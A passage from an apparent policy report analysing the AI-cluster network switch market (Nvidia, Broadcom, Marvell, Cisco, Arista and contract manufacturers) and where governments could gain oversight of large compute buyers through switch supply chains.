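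Dell'Oro Group found that Ethernet then extended its lead in the second quarter. Its *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) covers the third quarter, when Ethernet scale-up networks also reached volume production. Total Ethernet sales now include some switches that compete with NVLink inside the rack, so they are a less precise measure of the move away from InfiniBand than before.

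DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026) reports that shipments of 1.6 Tbps Ethernet ports for AI passed one million in the third quarter. A 102.4 Tbps switch has 64 such ports, so a million ports is about 15,600 switches. If they all went into two-tier networks that gave each processor 800 gigabits per second, they could connect roughly 670,000 processors. A register of the fastest switches would have to cover tens of thousands of devices a year, which seems manageable.

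### Why buyers moved

Dell'Oro attributes the adoption of Ethernet mainly to supply. Clusters have grown while components have been scarce, and a company that needs thousands of switches doesn't want to wait for a single supplier. An Ethernet buyer can divide an order among several makers of switches and switch chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI have all adopted Ethernet, and Google is another large buyer.

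The size of the newest clusters probably matters too. A cluster with 100,000 network cards needs more addresses than a single InfiniBand subnet can provide. Large cloud companies already run Ethernet networks of that size and have engineers who know them well.

The technical case for InfiniBand has also weakened. Prickett Morgan argues that Ethernet is gaining many of InfiniBand's capabilities and some that InfiniBand lacks. He also expects Ethernet to benefit as companies spend more on running models for customers, and not only on training them. Many supercomputing laboratories and some AI centres still prefer InfiniBand.

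### What the move does to control through InfiniBand

In late 2023, a rule on InfiniBand switches would have covered more than four-fifths of spending on switches for AI clusters, and nearly all of that share went to Nvidia. By early 2026, it would have covered about a third. The rule would also have affected many scientific supercomputers and missed some of the companies that build the largest AI clusters.

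Even the figure for 2023 overstates how much control was available. Many buyers chose InfiniBand because it worked best, and some would have accepted slower Ethernet if a government had attached limits to InfiniBand. Unlike NVSwitch, Quantum can be replaced with Ethernet switches from several suppliers. The change would require money and engineering time, but it would be easiest for a company planning a new cluster, and new clusters are what a government would most want to control.

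A refusal to sell could still hurt a buyer for a while. In its report on the second quarter of 2026, Dell'Oro expected supply to limit this market for at least another one to two years. A company that lost its place in Nvidia's queue might have to join the back of another supplier's, and a delay of several months matters when AI is advancing this quickly. Nvidia's leverage will shrink as production catches up.

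A government could write the rule for all of Nvidia's scale-out switches, whichever standard they use. That would cover much more of the market, because Nvidia is also one of the two largest sellers of Ethernet switches for AI clusters. But a buyer could avoid the rule by ordering Ethernet switches with Broadcom chips, so the government would need a similar rule for Broadcom.

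## Broadcom, whose switch chips go into other companies' boxes

Broadcom, an American chip designer, competes with Nvidia in Ethernet for AI clusters, but it mostly sells *merchant silicon*, chips that other companies build into their own switches. A rule for Broadcom would therefore apply to a seller that often doesn't know where its chips end up.

### Three families of chip

Broadcom's *Tomahawk* switch chips connect racks to one another. The company first shipped Tomahawk 6 in June 2025, according to insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025). At 102.4 Tbps, it had twice the capacity of any other Ethernet switch chip on sale. It was the first major update since Tomahawk 5 in 2022, according to GIXtools' *Broadcom’s 102.4 Tbps Tomahawk 6 targets million-XPU AI clusters*. Broadcom began shipping it in production volume in March 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom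 Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch* (2026).

Data enters and leaves a switch chip over *lanes*, electrical connections that each carry data at a fixed rate. The Next Platform reports that one version of Tomahawk 6 has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second and another has 1,024 lanes of 100 gigabits per second. With eight lanes to a port, the first version supports 64 ports of 1.6 terabits per second and the second supports 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second. The second version suits buyers whose cables and network cards still use 100-gigabit lanes.

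Buyers badly want each new generation because one chip replaces six older ones. A Tomahawk 5 chip has 64 ports of 800 gigabits, so an engineer who wants a box with 128 such ports needs six of them. Four chips each use 32 ports for outside connections and 32 for links inside the box, and the other two chips join those four together. Many packets then pass through three chips instead of one.

Chief executive Hock Tan said on Broadcom's earnings call of 2 September 2026 that the company had just taped out Tomahawk 7, its next switch chip, meaning it had sent the finished design to the foundry (StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). Tomahawk 7 will have a bandwidth of about 200 Tbps. The Next Platform had expected it around mid-2027. Tomahawk 6 took nine months from first shipments to production volume, so a similar pace would bring large numbers of Tomahawk 7s to data centres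 in 2028.

*Tomahawk Ultra*, which Broadcom introduced in July 2025, is for scale-up networks. It has half of Tomahawk 6's capacity but can pass on a packet in about 250 billionths of a second. An ordinary Ethernet switch drops packets when its memory fills up, and the sender has to detect the loss and resend them. Tomahawk Ultra instead makes the sender wait until there is room, and if a packet arrives damaged, the two ends of that link repair the loss themselves. A processor therefore spends much less time waiting to read another processor's memory.

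Charlie Kawwas, the head of Broadcom's chip business, said on the September call that customers were starting to install Tomahawk Ultra in the quarter that began in August 2026. Other customers use Tomahawk 6 for scale-up. Broadcom says that Tomahawk 6 can connect 512 processors over 200-gigabit links, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. That gives each processor only one link, which is very little bandwidth for scale-up. Matching the NVLink bandwidth of a Blackwell processor, 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, would take 36 such links per processor and therefore 36 Tomahawk 6 chips for the group of 512.

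The market for these chips is likely to grow. According to Shilov's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026), Marvell has cancelled its switches for native UALink, the open rival to NVLink, and will make Ethernet-based scale-up products instead. The box maker Arista also has new designs for Ethernet scale-up, with AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft among the partners, as Cooney reported in October in *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (2026).

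The third family, *Jericho*, connects data centres to each other. Tan said in September 2025 that customers were having difficulties as their clusters grew beyond 100,000 nodes, according to AllMind's *Q3 2025 Broadcom Inc Earnings Call*. A company that can't get enough power or space at one site may spread a cluster over several.

Ordinary switch chips don't have enough memory to handle congestion on long-distance links. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel through 100 kilometres of fibre. If a congested switch at the far end signals the sender to slow down, data will keep arriving at full speed for another millisecond, because the signal has to reach the sender and the data sent before then still has to arrive. A single 800-gigabit link delivers 100 megabytes in that time, so a few such links could fill all the memory on an ordinary switch chip. Jericho chips have *deep buffers*,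 separate memory inside the same package that holds the excess data until the chip can send it on.

| Chip | Capacity | Typical ports | Date | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 Tbps | 64 of 1.6 Tbps or 128 of 800 Gbps | First shipped June 2025 | Joining racks, and some scale-up |
| Tomahawk 7 | About 200 Tbps | Probably 128 of 1.6 Tbps | Taped out by September 2026 | Joining racks |
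| Tomahawk Ultra | 51.2 Tbps | 64 of 800 Gbps | Introduced July 2025 | Scale-up |
| Jericho 4 | 51.2 Tbps | 800 Gbps, in groups of four if needed | Introduced August 2025 | Joining data centres |

Broadcom designed Tomahawk 6 to work with its Jericho switches and its own Thor network cards, according to TechInsights' *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Ushers in the Terabit Ethernet Era* (2025). But a buyer doesn't have to take the whole set, because all these products use standard Ethernet. Kawwas presents this as a selling point, saying "anybody can connect to it". It also means Broadcom has far less hold over customers than Nvidia gets from NVLink.

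### How many switches contain a Broadcom chip

Market researchers usually credit a switch to the company that sells the box, so a switch that Arista sells with Broadcom's Tomahawk chip inside counts as Arista's. Most market-share tables therefore don't show Broadcom's importance, and public estimates that count by chip are poor.

Komachine puts Broadcom's share of the Ethernet switching market at about 80%, but gives no source, date or method, and doesn't say whether it measured chips, ports or revenue. The figure looks too high for AI clusters alone, since Nvidia is one of the two largest sellers of Ethernet switches for them and uses its own chips. It may be more accurate for data centres in general.

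Revenue gives a second, indirect estimate. Besides switch chips, Broadcom designs custom AI processors (XPUs) with large customers. These made up 73% of its $16.7 billion in AI chip revenue in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. Sean (2026), in *AI Cluster Networking, Explained*, subtracts them to get about $4.5 billion for networking, which includes optical parts as well as switch chips. Sean estimates Nvidia's networking revenue in nearly the same quarter at about $17.5 billion, almost four times as much. But Nvidia sells finished switches, network cards and cables, while Broadcom sells mostly components, so the two companies could be selling similar numbers of switch chips.

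Broadcom's customer list shows its reach better than either number. According to Kawwas, nearly all of the large AI companies that design XPUs with Broadcom use Tomahawk 6, as do some that don't work with Broadcom on XPUs. This has been true for several generations. TechPowerUp's *Broadcom Ships 25.6 Tbps Network Switch on 7 nm Chip* names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as users of Tomahawk 4. Federowicz adds Alibaba and Tencent in *Broadcom Ships its first 25.6 TBps switch on 7nm*.

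Companies that build switches depend on Broadcom too. Arista built its 7060XE7 switches around Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip (ServerNews, *СЖО и 1,6 Тбит/с на порт*, 2026). Among smaller companies, Micas Networks has introduced a range of Tomahawk 6 switches (ServerNews, *Micas Networks представила коммутаторы класса 102,4 Тбит/с на базе Broadcom Tomahawk 6*, 2026), and DriveNets has been preparing rack systems that use the chip (Telecompaper, *DriveNets prepares Q3 release of Tomahawk 6-powered rack systems*). Celestica, a contract manufacturer, builds many of the switches that large cloud companies design for themselves.

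### One chip's route to a data centre

Broadcom's engineers in North America, Asia and Europe design the Tomahawk 6, a switch chip used in AI clusters. According to Broadcom's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for the year to November 2025, many of its engineers work near its top customers, which helps it learn what they will want. At the design stage, Broadcom has a good idea of who the biggest users will be but hasn't assigned any chips to them.

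TSMC then makes the silicon. One large piece processes the packets and smaller pieces around it drive the lanes. TSMC makes about 95% of Broadcom's wafers, according to Medici List's summary of the same annual report. Broadcom couldn't quickly move this chip to another foundry, because its engineers would have to adapt the design to that foundry's process and test it again. It has more options for packaging and testing, including TSMC itself and companies such as Amkor and Advanced Semiconductor Engineering.

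The number of chips involved is small. Eight clusters of 131,072 processors each, over a million processors, would need about 24,600 Tomahawk 6 chips to give every processor 800 gigabits per second. If each chip's central piece is as large as TSMC's equipment can print in one exposure, a wafer holds roughly 60 of them, so the order would need about 410 wafers, plus some extra for defects. An inspector could keep track of that many, but a buyer who expected a new rule could also stockpile several years' worth of chips without straining factory capacity.

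Most finished chips go to a warehouse in Malaysia, and how much Broadcom knows about their final destination varies. Distributors accounted for 48% of its company-wide revenue in fiscal 2025, but that includes its large software business, so the share for switch chips could be quite different. Some customers insist on contracting directly with Broadcom and name the manufacturer that will receive the chips. Broadcom then knows whose data centre the switch is for, even though it ships the chips to the manufacturer.

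A chip's delivery address may not show who will end up with it. Broadcom believes that many of the products it ships to China go into devices sold by American and European customers, according to the part of its annual report reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. A government that judged sales by country of delivery would therefore flag many chips on their way to permitted buyers. It could also miss a chip that was sent to a factory in a friendly country and built into a switch for a forbidden country.

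| Step | Who can identify the final user | What Broadcom could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Broadcom, for its largest customers only | Build in a limit or a way of recording use |
| Fabrication and packaging | Usually nobody at TSMC or the packaging firm | Order fewer chips |
| Sale of the chip | Broadcom if the user has a contract with it, otherwise perhaps the distributor or box maker | Report or refuse the order, or ask for the user's name first |
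| Sale of the box | The box maker, or a reseller | Require the box maker by contract to pass on its records |
| Operation | The data centre's owner | Withhold updates and support |

Broadcom knows the most about the buyers that would most concern governments. It has six XPU customers, and Tan named Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among them. Before it includes a planned deployment in its forecasts, it works out with the customer how much land, power and building space is ready. In June 2026 it set up a financing scheme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Broadcom may guarantee part of the equipment's later value, so it has a financial reason to track it.

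Tan believes that this small group accounts for the vast majority of demand for AI computing. He is a seller describing his own customers, and some large AI developers are outside the group. Still, Broadcom would have trouble identifying the final buyer mainly when that buyer is medium-sized, such as a smaller cloud company that orders a few hundred switches through a reseller. For those buyers, Broadcom would need the box makers' help.

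### What Broadcom keeps after the sale

A Tomahawk chip does nothing until software sets it up. Broadcom supplies this software as a *software development kit*, a library of code that turns general instructions into changes inside the chip. For example, to send packets for a certain rack out through port 17, a switch's operating system passes an instruction to Broadcom's library, which translates it into changes to the chip's tables. A small driver then writes those changes into the chip.

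Broadcom gives its most detailed chip documentation only to customers that sign a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders would find it very hard to write a replacement for its library. Even SONiC, the open-source operating system, normally uses the library as compiled code, without the source, although the driver is open. Some box makers and large customers have licensed the library's source code and can change it themselves.

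Broadcom also writes firmware for small processors inside the chip. Tomahawk 4, for example, has four Arm processor cores to run this firmware, according to TechPowerUp.

Withholding updates would not stop a working switch. The library and the firmware are on the switch's own drive, and the chip forwards packets from tables in its own memory without contacting Broadcom. SONiC's "warm reboot" function uses those tables to keep packets moving while the operating system restarts. An owner who lost Broadcom's support would miss bug fixes and perhaps couldn't use newer optical modules. Those problems would build up over years, and by then the owner might be ready to replace the cluster anyway.

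Refusing to supply the kit for a new chip would do much more damage, because a box maker that bought Tomahawk 7s could not start them without it. But this threat works only before the box maker has the kit. And because the same library runs every chip of a given model, Broadcom could cut off Arista or Celestica this way, but not one particular data centre among their customers.

To control individual data centres, Broadcom would have to make each chip require a signed permission to start. Companies with the source code could remove a check in the library, so the check would have to be in the chip or in signed firmware. Tomahawk 7's design has already gone to the foundry, so a check that needs new circuits would probably have to wait for Tomahawk 8, which The Next Platform expected around 2029. Broadcom could add a firmware check sooner if the existing chips can verify signatures.

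### How much control a government could get through Broadcom

Broadcom's strongest hold over buyers at the moment is supply. An analyst on the September call had heard that Tomahawk 6 was almost sold out for the next year, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Kawwas didn't address this in his answer, but if it is true, Broadcom already has to decide which buyers get chips first. A government could ask it to put certain buyers last, or to require the final user's name before it confirms an order. Broadcom must follow American export rules, and it acknowledges in its annual report that it may have to stop selling to a customer that breaks them.

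Buyers have other options, however. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 has the same capacity, and so do the newest chips from Cisco and Marvell. *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) describes Marvell's chip. Broadcom had a lead in June 2025, but it has mostly gone. Changing supplier would still take a large operator some time, because its engineers would have to test new boxes and a different maker's library. That is more likely to delay a new cluster by months than to stop it.

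The chips' many uses are a bigger obstacle to learning about AI from Broadcom's sales. Ordinary data centres buy the same chips, and scale-up use makes the sales figures even harder to interpret. An order of 3,000 Tomahawk 6 chips would be enough to connect about 128,000 processors across racks at 800 gigabits per second each, but only about 42,700 if the buyer used the chips to match Blackwell's NVLink bandwidth. An inspector couldn't tell from the order alone which use the buyer intended.

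Sales records would be more useful as a check on other information. If a company declared a cluster of 50,000 Nvidia processors but had taken delivery of 6,000 Tomahawk 6 switches, enough for about 256,000 processors, an inspector would have good reason to ask why. The explanation could be innocent, such as a large scale-up network or a stock of spares. This check works best when the processors come from a different supplier, because if Broadcom also sold the company its XPUs, both records would come from the same source.

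Broadcom's own interests could also discourage it from reporting on its customers. It expects AI revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, most of it from the few companies whose clusters a government would want to watch. It is helping to finance two of them. If a reporting rule relied on Broadcom's judgement about what looked suspicious, the company would have to act against its best customers. It would have much less room to ignore suspicious activity if the rule required the same record for every chip, with penalties for gaps.

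## Marvell and Cisco as other sources of the fastest switch chips

Marvell and Cisco, also American companies, have designed Ethernet switch chips with the same 102.4 Tbps capacity as Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 and Nvidia's Spectrum-6. If a government limited only Nvidia and Broadcom, buyers could turn to Marvell and Cisco. How much that would weaken the limits depends on how many chips the two companies could deliver, and how soon.

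### Marvell's Teralynx T100

Marvell (2026) announced the Teralynx T100 on 1 June and promised customers the first samples that quarter. In mid-July, Prickett Morgan still expected them "any day now". Samples are for testing, and chips ship in large numbers only later. The Tomahawk 6 took nine months to go from first shipments to production volume, and at that pace the T100 would reach production volume in about spring 2027. Marvell named no customers when it announced the chip.

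The T100 can have up to 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second, so it would suit the same two-tier networks as the Tomahawk 6. Marvell also claims the lowest latency of any chip this size, but gives no figure. It puts typical power use at under 1,000 watts, up to 25% less than competing chips. A 25% reduction would save about one megawatt in a cluster of 131,072 processors with 3,072 switches. The cluster's racks would use over 200 megawatts, assuming 72 processors per rack and Marvell's figure of 120 kilowatts per rack. Availability will probably matter more to buyers than a saving of half a percent.

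Marvell entered this market in 2021 by buying Innovium, a start-up founded in 2015, for $1.1 billion. Prickett Morgan reports that by 2025 Marvell had sold more than 20 million Teralynx ports of 400 gigabits per second, which he estimates to be about 1.25 million switches. That number of switches looks too high. A 12.8 Tbps chip has 32 such ports and a 51.2 Tbps chip has 128, so the number of chips is more likely between 160,000 and 625,000. Even at the low end of that range, Marvell has been making switch chips in quantity for years.

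Most of Marvell's switch growth still comes from the previous generation of chips. According to Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026) of Marvell's August earnings call, chief executive Matt Murphy expected revenue from scale-out switches to more than double this fiscal year, driven by 51.2 Tbps products. He said the business was heading toward $1 billion a year in revenue. Broadcom's networking revenue, which includes optical parts, was about $4.5 billion in one quarter.

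Marvell has also entered the market for scale-up networks by buying other companies. By March 2026 it had bought XConn, which designs switches for links between processors and memory, and Celestial AI, which develops optical links. It expected them to bring in a combined $250 million or so in fiscal 2028, according to AllMind's *Q4 2026 Marvell Technology Inc Earnings Call*. In November it agreed to buy Lumentum, a maker of lasers and other optical parts, for $115 billion in shares. *Marvell to buy Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal* (Uko, 2026) reports that the companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2028. Until then, a competition authority reviewing the deal could ask Marvell for promises about how it sells its products.

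Marvell's plans for scale-up switches have been less steady than its spending. In August, Murphy said that Marvell would support UALink, ESUN and Nvidia's NVLink Fusion with switches designed for each. Shilov reported that Marvell had cancelled the native UALink switch by early December. A government counting alternative suppliers should therefore give little weight to chips that a company has only announced.

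### Cisco's Silicon One G300

Cisco (2026) announced the Silicon One G300 in February and said that the chip, and switch boxes built around it, would ship during the year. The G300's specifications closely resemble those of the Tomahawk 6. Both chips have 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second and are made on a 3-nanometre process, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric*.

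Unlike Broadcom, Cisco sells complete switches. It puts the G300 into its N9000 and 8000 models, with its own operating systems and management software. It also sells Silicon One chips on their own, and Meta has built switches around earlier ones. A data sheet from Cisco (2026) describes the G300 as a standalone processor that others can use to build switches for very large data centres.

Cisco should usually know the final user when it sells chips directly to a cloud company. Sales of complete switches can be harder to trace. Cisco's announcement includes endorsements from buyers such as du, a telecoms company in the United Arab Emirates, and the cloud company Cirrascale, but also from resellers such as CDW and Computacenter. When a reseller handles the order, it may be the only company that has a reliable delivery address for the switches.

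Cisco says the G300 raises network utilisation by 33% and cuts the time to complete a job by 28%, compared with a simulated network that did not optimise its paths. IEEE ComSoc cites the 33% in a comparison with Broadcom, but Broadcom's chips also balance traffic across paths, so the figure doesn't show that Cisco's are better. Cisco's two figures are also hard to reconcile, because a third more throughput would shorten a job by only 25% even if the job did nothing but move data. The remaining gain might come from shorter waits for the slowest transfers.

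A Cisco executive told SiliconANGLE (2026) that other chipmakers were reaching the same class of raw capacity, and that Cisco's advantage was in balancing traffic and in sending detailed measurements to the software that schedules jobs. Having more chips of similar capacity helps buyers who need a second supplier.

### What the two makers control after the sale

Customers can install new software on the T100 and G300 to change which parts of a packet the chip reads and what it does with them. An ordinary switch chip handles only the kinds of packet its designers planned for. Marvell's *Teralynx T100 Data Center Switch* presents reprogramming as a way to support new network standards without making a new chip.

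A regulator could use the same flexibility. The T100 can already trace a packet's path and record why it dropped a packet. Marvell or Cisco could perhaps add a function that records which groups of processors exchange data, and send it to switches already in use. With a less flexible chip, a government might have to wait for the next generation of chips. But the owner could refuse the update or later remove it, unless the chip accepted only signed programs.

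Cisco's management software gives it extra influence. Its Nexus One software can link network measurements to particular AI jobs, which gives a much better idea of what a cluster is doing than port counters do. Some customers also manage their switches through Nexus Hyperfabric, a Cisco cloud service. Cisco could in principle see changes to those networks as they happen, or withdraw the service. But a buyer with something to hide would manage its switches locally. For customers who can't send data elsewhere, Cisco already offers to analyse measurements where they are stored.

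Marvell has less contact with its chips once they are in a data centre. It supplies the development kit, which is compatible across the Teralynx range, and it supports SONiC. When its 51.2 Tbps chip entered volume production, Marvell said operators were increasingly insisting on open network software. Such software makes it easier for customers to move from Broadcom to Marvell, and also to leave Marvell later.

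### Why so few companies can make these chips

Marvell says further gains in switch performance depend on faster SerDes and better packaging (Liu, 2026, *Marvell says SerDes and packaging are key hurdles in switch chip development*). *SerDes* (serialiser/deserialiser) circuits move data on and off the chip. Inside the chip, data travels along many relatively slow parallel wires. A SerDes combines it into one very fast stream for the outside connection, and another SerDes at the far end splits it up again.

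At these speeds the signal is hard to read. Each lane uses four voltage levels, so every pulse carries two bits. To deliver 200 gigabits per second of useful data, the T100's SerDes run at 224 gigabits, or 112 billion pulses, per second. An electrical signal moves little more than a millimetre along a circuit board in the time one pulse lasts, so dozens of pulses are on the same wire at once. They weaken and blur into one another, and the receiver has to work out which of the four levels each one started at. Engineers have to redesign much of this circuitry for every new manufacturing process, and then make 512 copies work together on a hot chip.

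Packaging joins the silicon to the circuit board. Each lane needs a pair of wires in each direction, so 512 lanes need 2,048 high-speed wires, all leaving an area a few centimetres across. The package must also carry away about a kilowatt of heat. Marvell sells versions of the T100 that attach copper cables or optical parts directly to the package, which shortens the electrical signal's path.

The T100's silicon is close to the largest piece that the factory's equipment can print in one exposure. Broadcom puts its SerDes on separate small pieces, while Marvell keeps everything on one. This saves the power needed to move data between pieces, but a defect is more likely to spoil a large chip. From a photograph of the T100, Prickett Morgan estimates that it has 608 SerDes, 19% more than it needs, so that Marvell can still sell chips with some faulty ones. The estimate is rough, because 608 would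 require eight SerDes in each of the 76 blocks he counted, but he assumes four. A chip this large has little room to grow, so packaging several pieces together will probably matter more for the next doubling of capacity.

A new company would also need a lot of money and time. Common estimates put the cost of designing a complex 3-nanometre chip at several hundred million dollars. Innovium took about five years from its founding to sell a million ports in a year, when the fastest chips had a quarter of today's capacity. Even a rich company can fail. Intel bought the switch-chip maker Barefoot Networks in 2019 and stopped developing new switch chips in 2023.

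No start-up appears to be shipping a comparable chip yet. Xsight Labs, an Israeli company, sells a 12.8 Tbps chip, and Upscale AI has been developing its SkyHammer switch for scale-up networks. A start-up that succeeds may soon be bought by a larger company, as Innovium was by Marvell. The number of non-Chinese suppliers at the top speed will probably stay at four for the next two or three years.

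### Where the designers work and which governments can reach them

Marvell's Teralynx team came from Innovium, which was headquartered in Silicon Valley, as Marvell is. Marvell also has a long-established group in Israel that designs other switch chips.

Cisco's Silicon One began with Leaba Semiconductor, an Israeli start-up that Cisco bought in 2016 for about $320 million. Cisco introduced the first Silicon One chip in 2019, and Israel remains a centre of the design work. Leaba's founders had earlier started Dune Networks, which Broadcom bought in 2009. Dune's designs grew into Broadcom's Jericho family. Nvidia's switch business also came from Israel, through Mellanox, so a small community of engineers has shaped products at three of the four companies.

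| Government | What it can reach | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The headquarters of all four makers | License exports, require customer records, set design rules |
| Israel | Design teams at Nvidia and Cisco, and some at Broadcom and Marvell | Restrict the transfer of designs and know-how abroad |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make the chips | Restrict exports of finished silicon |

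Israel's influence would be strongest over future chips. Once Cisco has sent a finished design to TSMC, TSMC can keep making the chip without further help from Israel. Cisco could also move some of the work to engineers elsewhere, though losing an experienced SerDes or switch team mid-project would probably delay the next generation by a year or more.

The United States has by far the broadest reach. It can regulate Marvell and Cisco under the same law as Nvidia and Broadcom, wherever their engineers work. It would have little reason to cover only two of the four companies, unless it had started with those two and not yet regulated the others, or was relying on a voluntary agreement that the others refused to join.

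### If a rule bound only Nvidia and Broadcom

If Nvidia and Broadcom could no longer sell scale-out switches to certain buyers, a single buyer could replace them fairly quickly. A cluster of 131,072 processors with 800 gigabits per second each needs 3,072 chips of 102.4 Tbps. Even if half the chips on every wafer were faulty, making them would take only about 100 wafers.

The buyer wouldn't have to wait for the T100 either, because it could build the network from 6,144 of Marvell's 51.2 Tbps chips, which are already in volume production. Those chips would equal about 4% of the switching capacity Marvell had sold by 2025. Cisco could offer finished G300 boxes, but Marvell's customer would need a box maker with a suitable design. Testing and delivery might take three to nine months, depending mostly on which other customers were in the queue.

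Replacing Nvidia and Broadcom across the whole market would take much longer. Makers shipped about a million 1.6 Tbps Ethernet ports for AI in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in capacity to about 15,600 chips of 102.4 Tbps, and Nvidia and Broadcom probably supplied most of them. Marvell's switch revenue would have to double about four times to match Broadcom's current networking revenue, without counting Nvidia's. Wafer supply would not be the main limit, since 15,600 good chips would need only about 520 wafers on the same assumption, fewer than TSMC processes at 3 nanometres in an ordinary day.

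The other parts of the supply chain would be slower. In August, Murphy described supply constraints across the industry, and Marvell was paying suppliers in advance to reserve capacity. Chips from a new order spend months in the factory before packaging and testing. Box makers would also need new circuit boards, because a T100 can't directly replace a Tomahawk. Marvell and Cisco would probably need one to two years to replace most of what Nvidia and Broadcom supply.

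Most governance rules would target a few buyers, so the shorter estimate is more relevant. If Nvidia and Broadcom refused to sell to a determined buyer, that buyer would face some months of delay and some extra expense. A milder rule, such as a duty to report large orders, might drive fewer buyers away because most would rather report their orders than test a new supplier, but those who did leave would be the ones a government most wanted to know about.

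Marvell and Cisco would also have to guess how long the gap would last. Neither would want to pay in advance for much extra capacity if the government was likely to extend the rule to them before the chips arrived. Announcing early that the rule would soon cover all four could limit the gap by discouraging that investment, though it would also give buyers a reason to stock up.

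## Arista, contract manufacturers and the open SONiC software

A data centre operator can buy a finished switch from a brand such as Arista, buy a plainer one directly from a factory, or design its own and pay a factory to build it. All three switches may contain the same Broadcom chip. They differ mainly in who controls the operating system, and therefore in who could remove a limit a government had placed in it.

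### Three ways to buy a switch box

Arista, based in Santa Clara, California, buys switch chips, designs switches around them and writes its own operating system, EOS. Contract manufacturers such as Jabil and Sanmina assemble the switches. Microsoft and Meta have long been Arista's largest customers, and banks and other big companies also buy from it. After the sale, Arista supplies repairs, software updates and a management program called CloudVision, which some customers use as an online service. A working switch would not stop if it lost updates, as with Broadcom's library.

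A customer that lost Arista's support could buy a switch with the same chip from another company and get nearly the same performance. Its engineers would have to rewrite their configurations and learn a different operating system, which probably does more than the hardware to keep smaller customers with Arista. The largest customers are less tied to Arista because some of its switches can also run SONiC or Meta's own operating system, FBOSS.

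Contract manufacturers also sell switches under their own names. Celestica, based in Toronto, has large factories in Thailand and Malaysia. Accton, based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, also sells under the Edgecore brand. Their *white-box switches* come without a brand-name vendor's operating system. They typically include a small program called ONIE, which installs whichever operating system the buyer chooses. The manufacturer can later withhold repairs and firmware updates, but the buyer can order a similar switch from another manufacturer.

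The biggest cloud companies often design their own switches and hire the same factories to build them. Meta, for example, has one 51.2 Tbps design with Broadcom's chip and another with Nvidia's, and it buys a third switch of that speed from Cisco. All three run Meta's FBOSS network software, so the company can change chip suppliers and keep the same software.

| | Arista | White box from Celestica or Accton | Cloud company's own design |
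|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the switch chip | Arista | The manufacturer | The cloud company |
| Operating system | Usually EOS | Buyer's choice, often SONiC | The cloud company's choice, such as SONiC or FBOSS |
| Who can identify the final user | Arista, or a reseller | The manufacturer, or a reseller | The cloud company and the manufacturer |
| What the seller can withhold later | Updates, repairs, management service | Firmware updates, repairs | Mostly future boxes |
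| Nearest replacement | A white box with the same chip | Another factory's white box | The same design from another factory |

White-box makers are the top choice of the large cloud companies that build AI clusters, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Analysis Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026). The buyers a government would most want to limit therefore tend to depend least on a switch maker's software.

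### Who sells the most boxes

The market research firms IDC and Dell'Oro Group publish the main rankings of switch sellers. IDC counts all Ethernet switches in data centres, including those that do no AI work. Its *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) gives Nvidia 21.5% and Arista 20.7% of about $10 billion in sales in the first quarter of 2026. Dell'Oro Group also ranks sellers in a narrower market, the networks that connect AI servers to one another. For the same quarter, it put Celestica first in that market, followed by Nvidia, Arista and Cisco.

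The order stayed the same in the second quarter. According to Dell'Oro Group, that was the first time spending on switches for these AI networks exceeded spending on those for the rest of the data centre. Cisco gained the most share in both quarters.

Arista ranks third partly because it had to defer much of its AI revenue. Dell'Oro Group says that including the deferred amount would have put it very close to Celestica and Nvidia. Sellers commonly defer revenue until the customer has tested and accepted the equipment, but Sean points out that the chip is ordered before then. A government that relied on revenue figures could therefore learn about a new cluster months late, and would do better to use records of chip orders and deliveries.

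IDC (2025) ranked Nvidia first in data-centre Ethernet in the second quarter of 2025, with a 25.9% share, but later said that Nvidia led for the first time in early 2026. Liang (2026) repeated the later claim in *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches*. The table shows the shares that IDC first published for each quarter.

| Quarter | Nvidia | Arista | Contract manufacturers selling directly |
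|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 21.2% | 21.5% | About 20% |
| April to June 2025 | 25.9% | 18.9% | 19.6% |
| July to September 2025 | 11.6% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| October to December 2025 | 15.2% | 19% | Not given |
| January to March 2026 | 21.5% | 20.7% | Not given |

IDC probably lowered its early figures later, which would explain why Nvidia's sales appear to fall from $2.3 billion to $1.0 billion in a single quarter during a boom. IDC says that Nvidia's sales grew 192.7% in the year to early 2026, which implies about $0.7 billion for the first quarter of 2025. IDC's *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 32.3% in the First Quarter of 2025* (2025) had given $1.46 billion for that quarter, about twice as much.

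IDC seems to have lowered its second-quarter figure too. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Commanding Lead In Datacenter Ethernet Switching* calculated from IDC's data that the market was worth $8.7 billion that quarter. *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 35.2% in the Third Quarter of 2025* (Butler and Jirovsky, 2025) later reported 18.2% growth from the second quarter to the third, which fits a second-quarter total of only about $7.5 billion. If the whole $1.2 billion difference came out of Nvidia's sales, Nvidia had about 14% of the market in mid-2025 and Arista about 22%.

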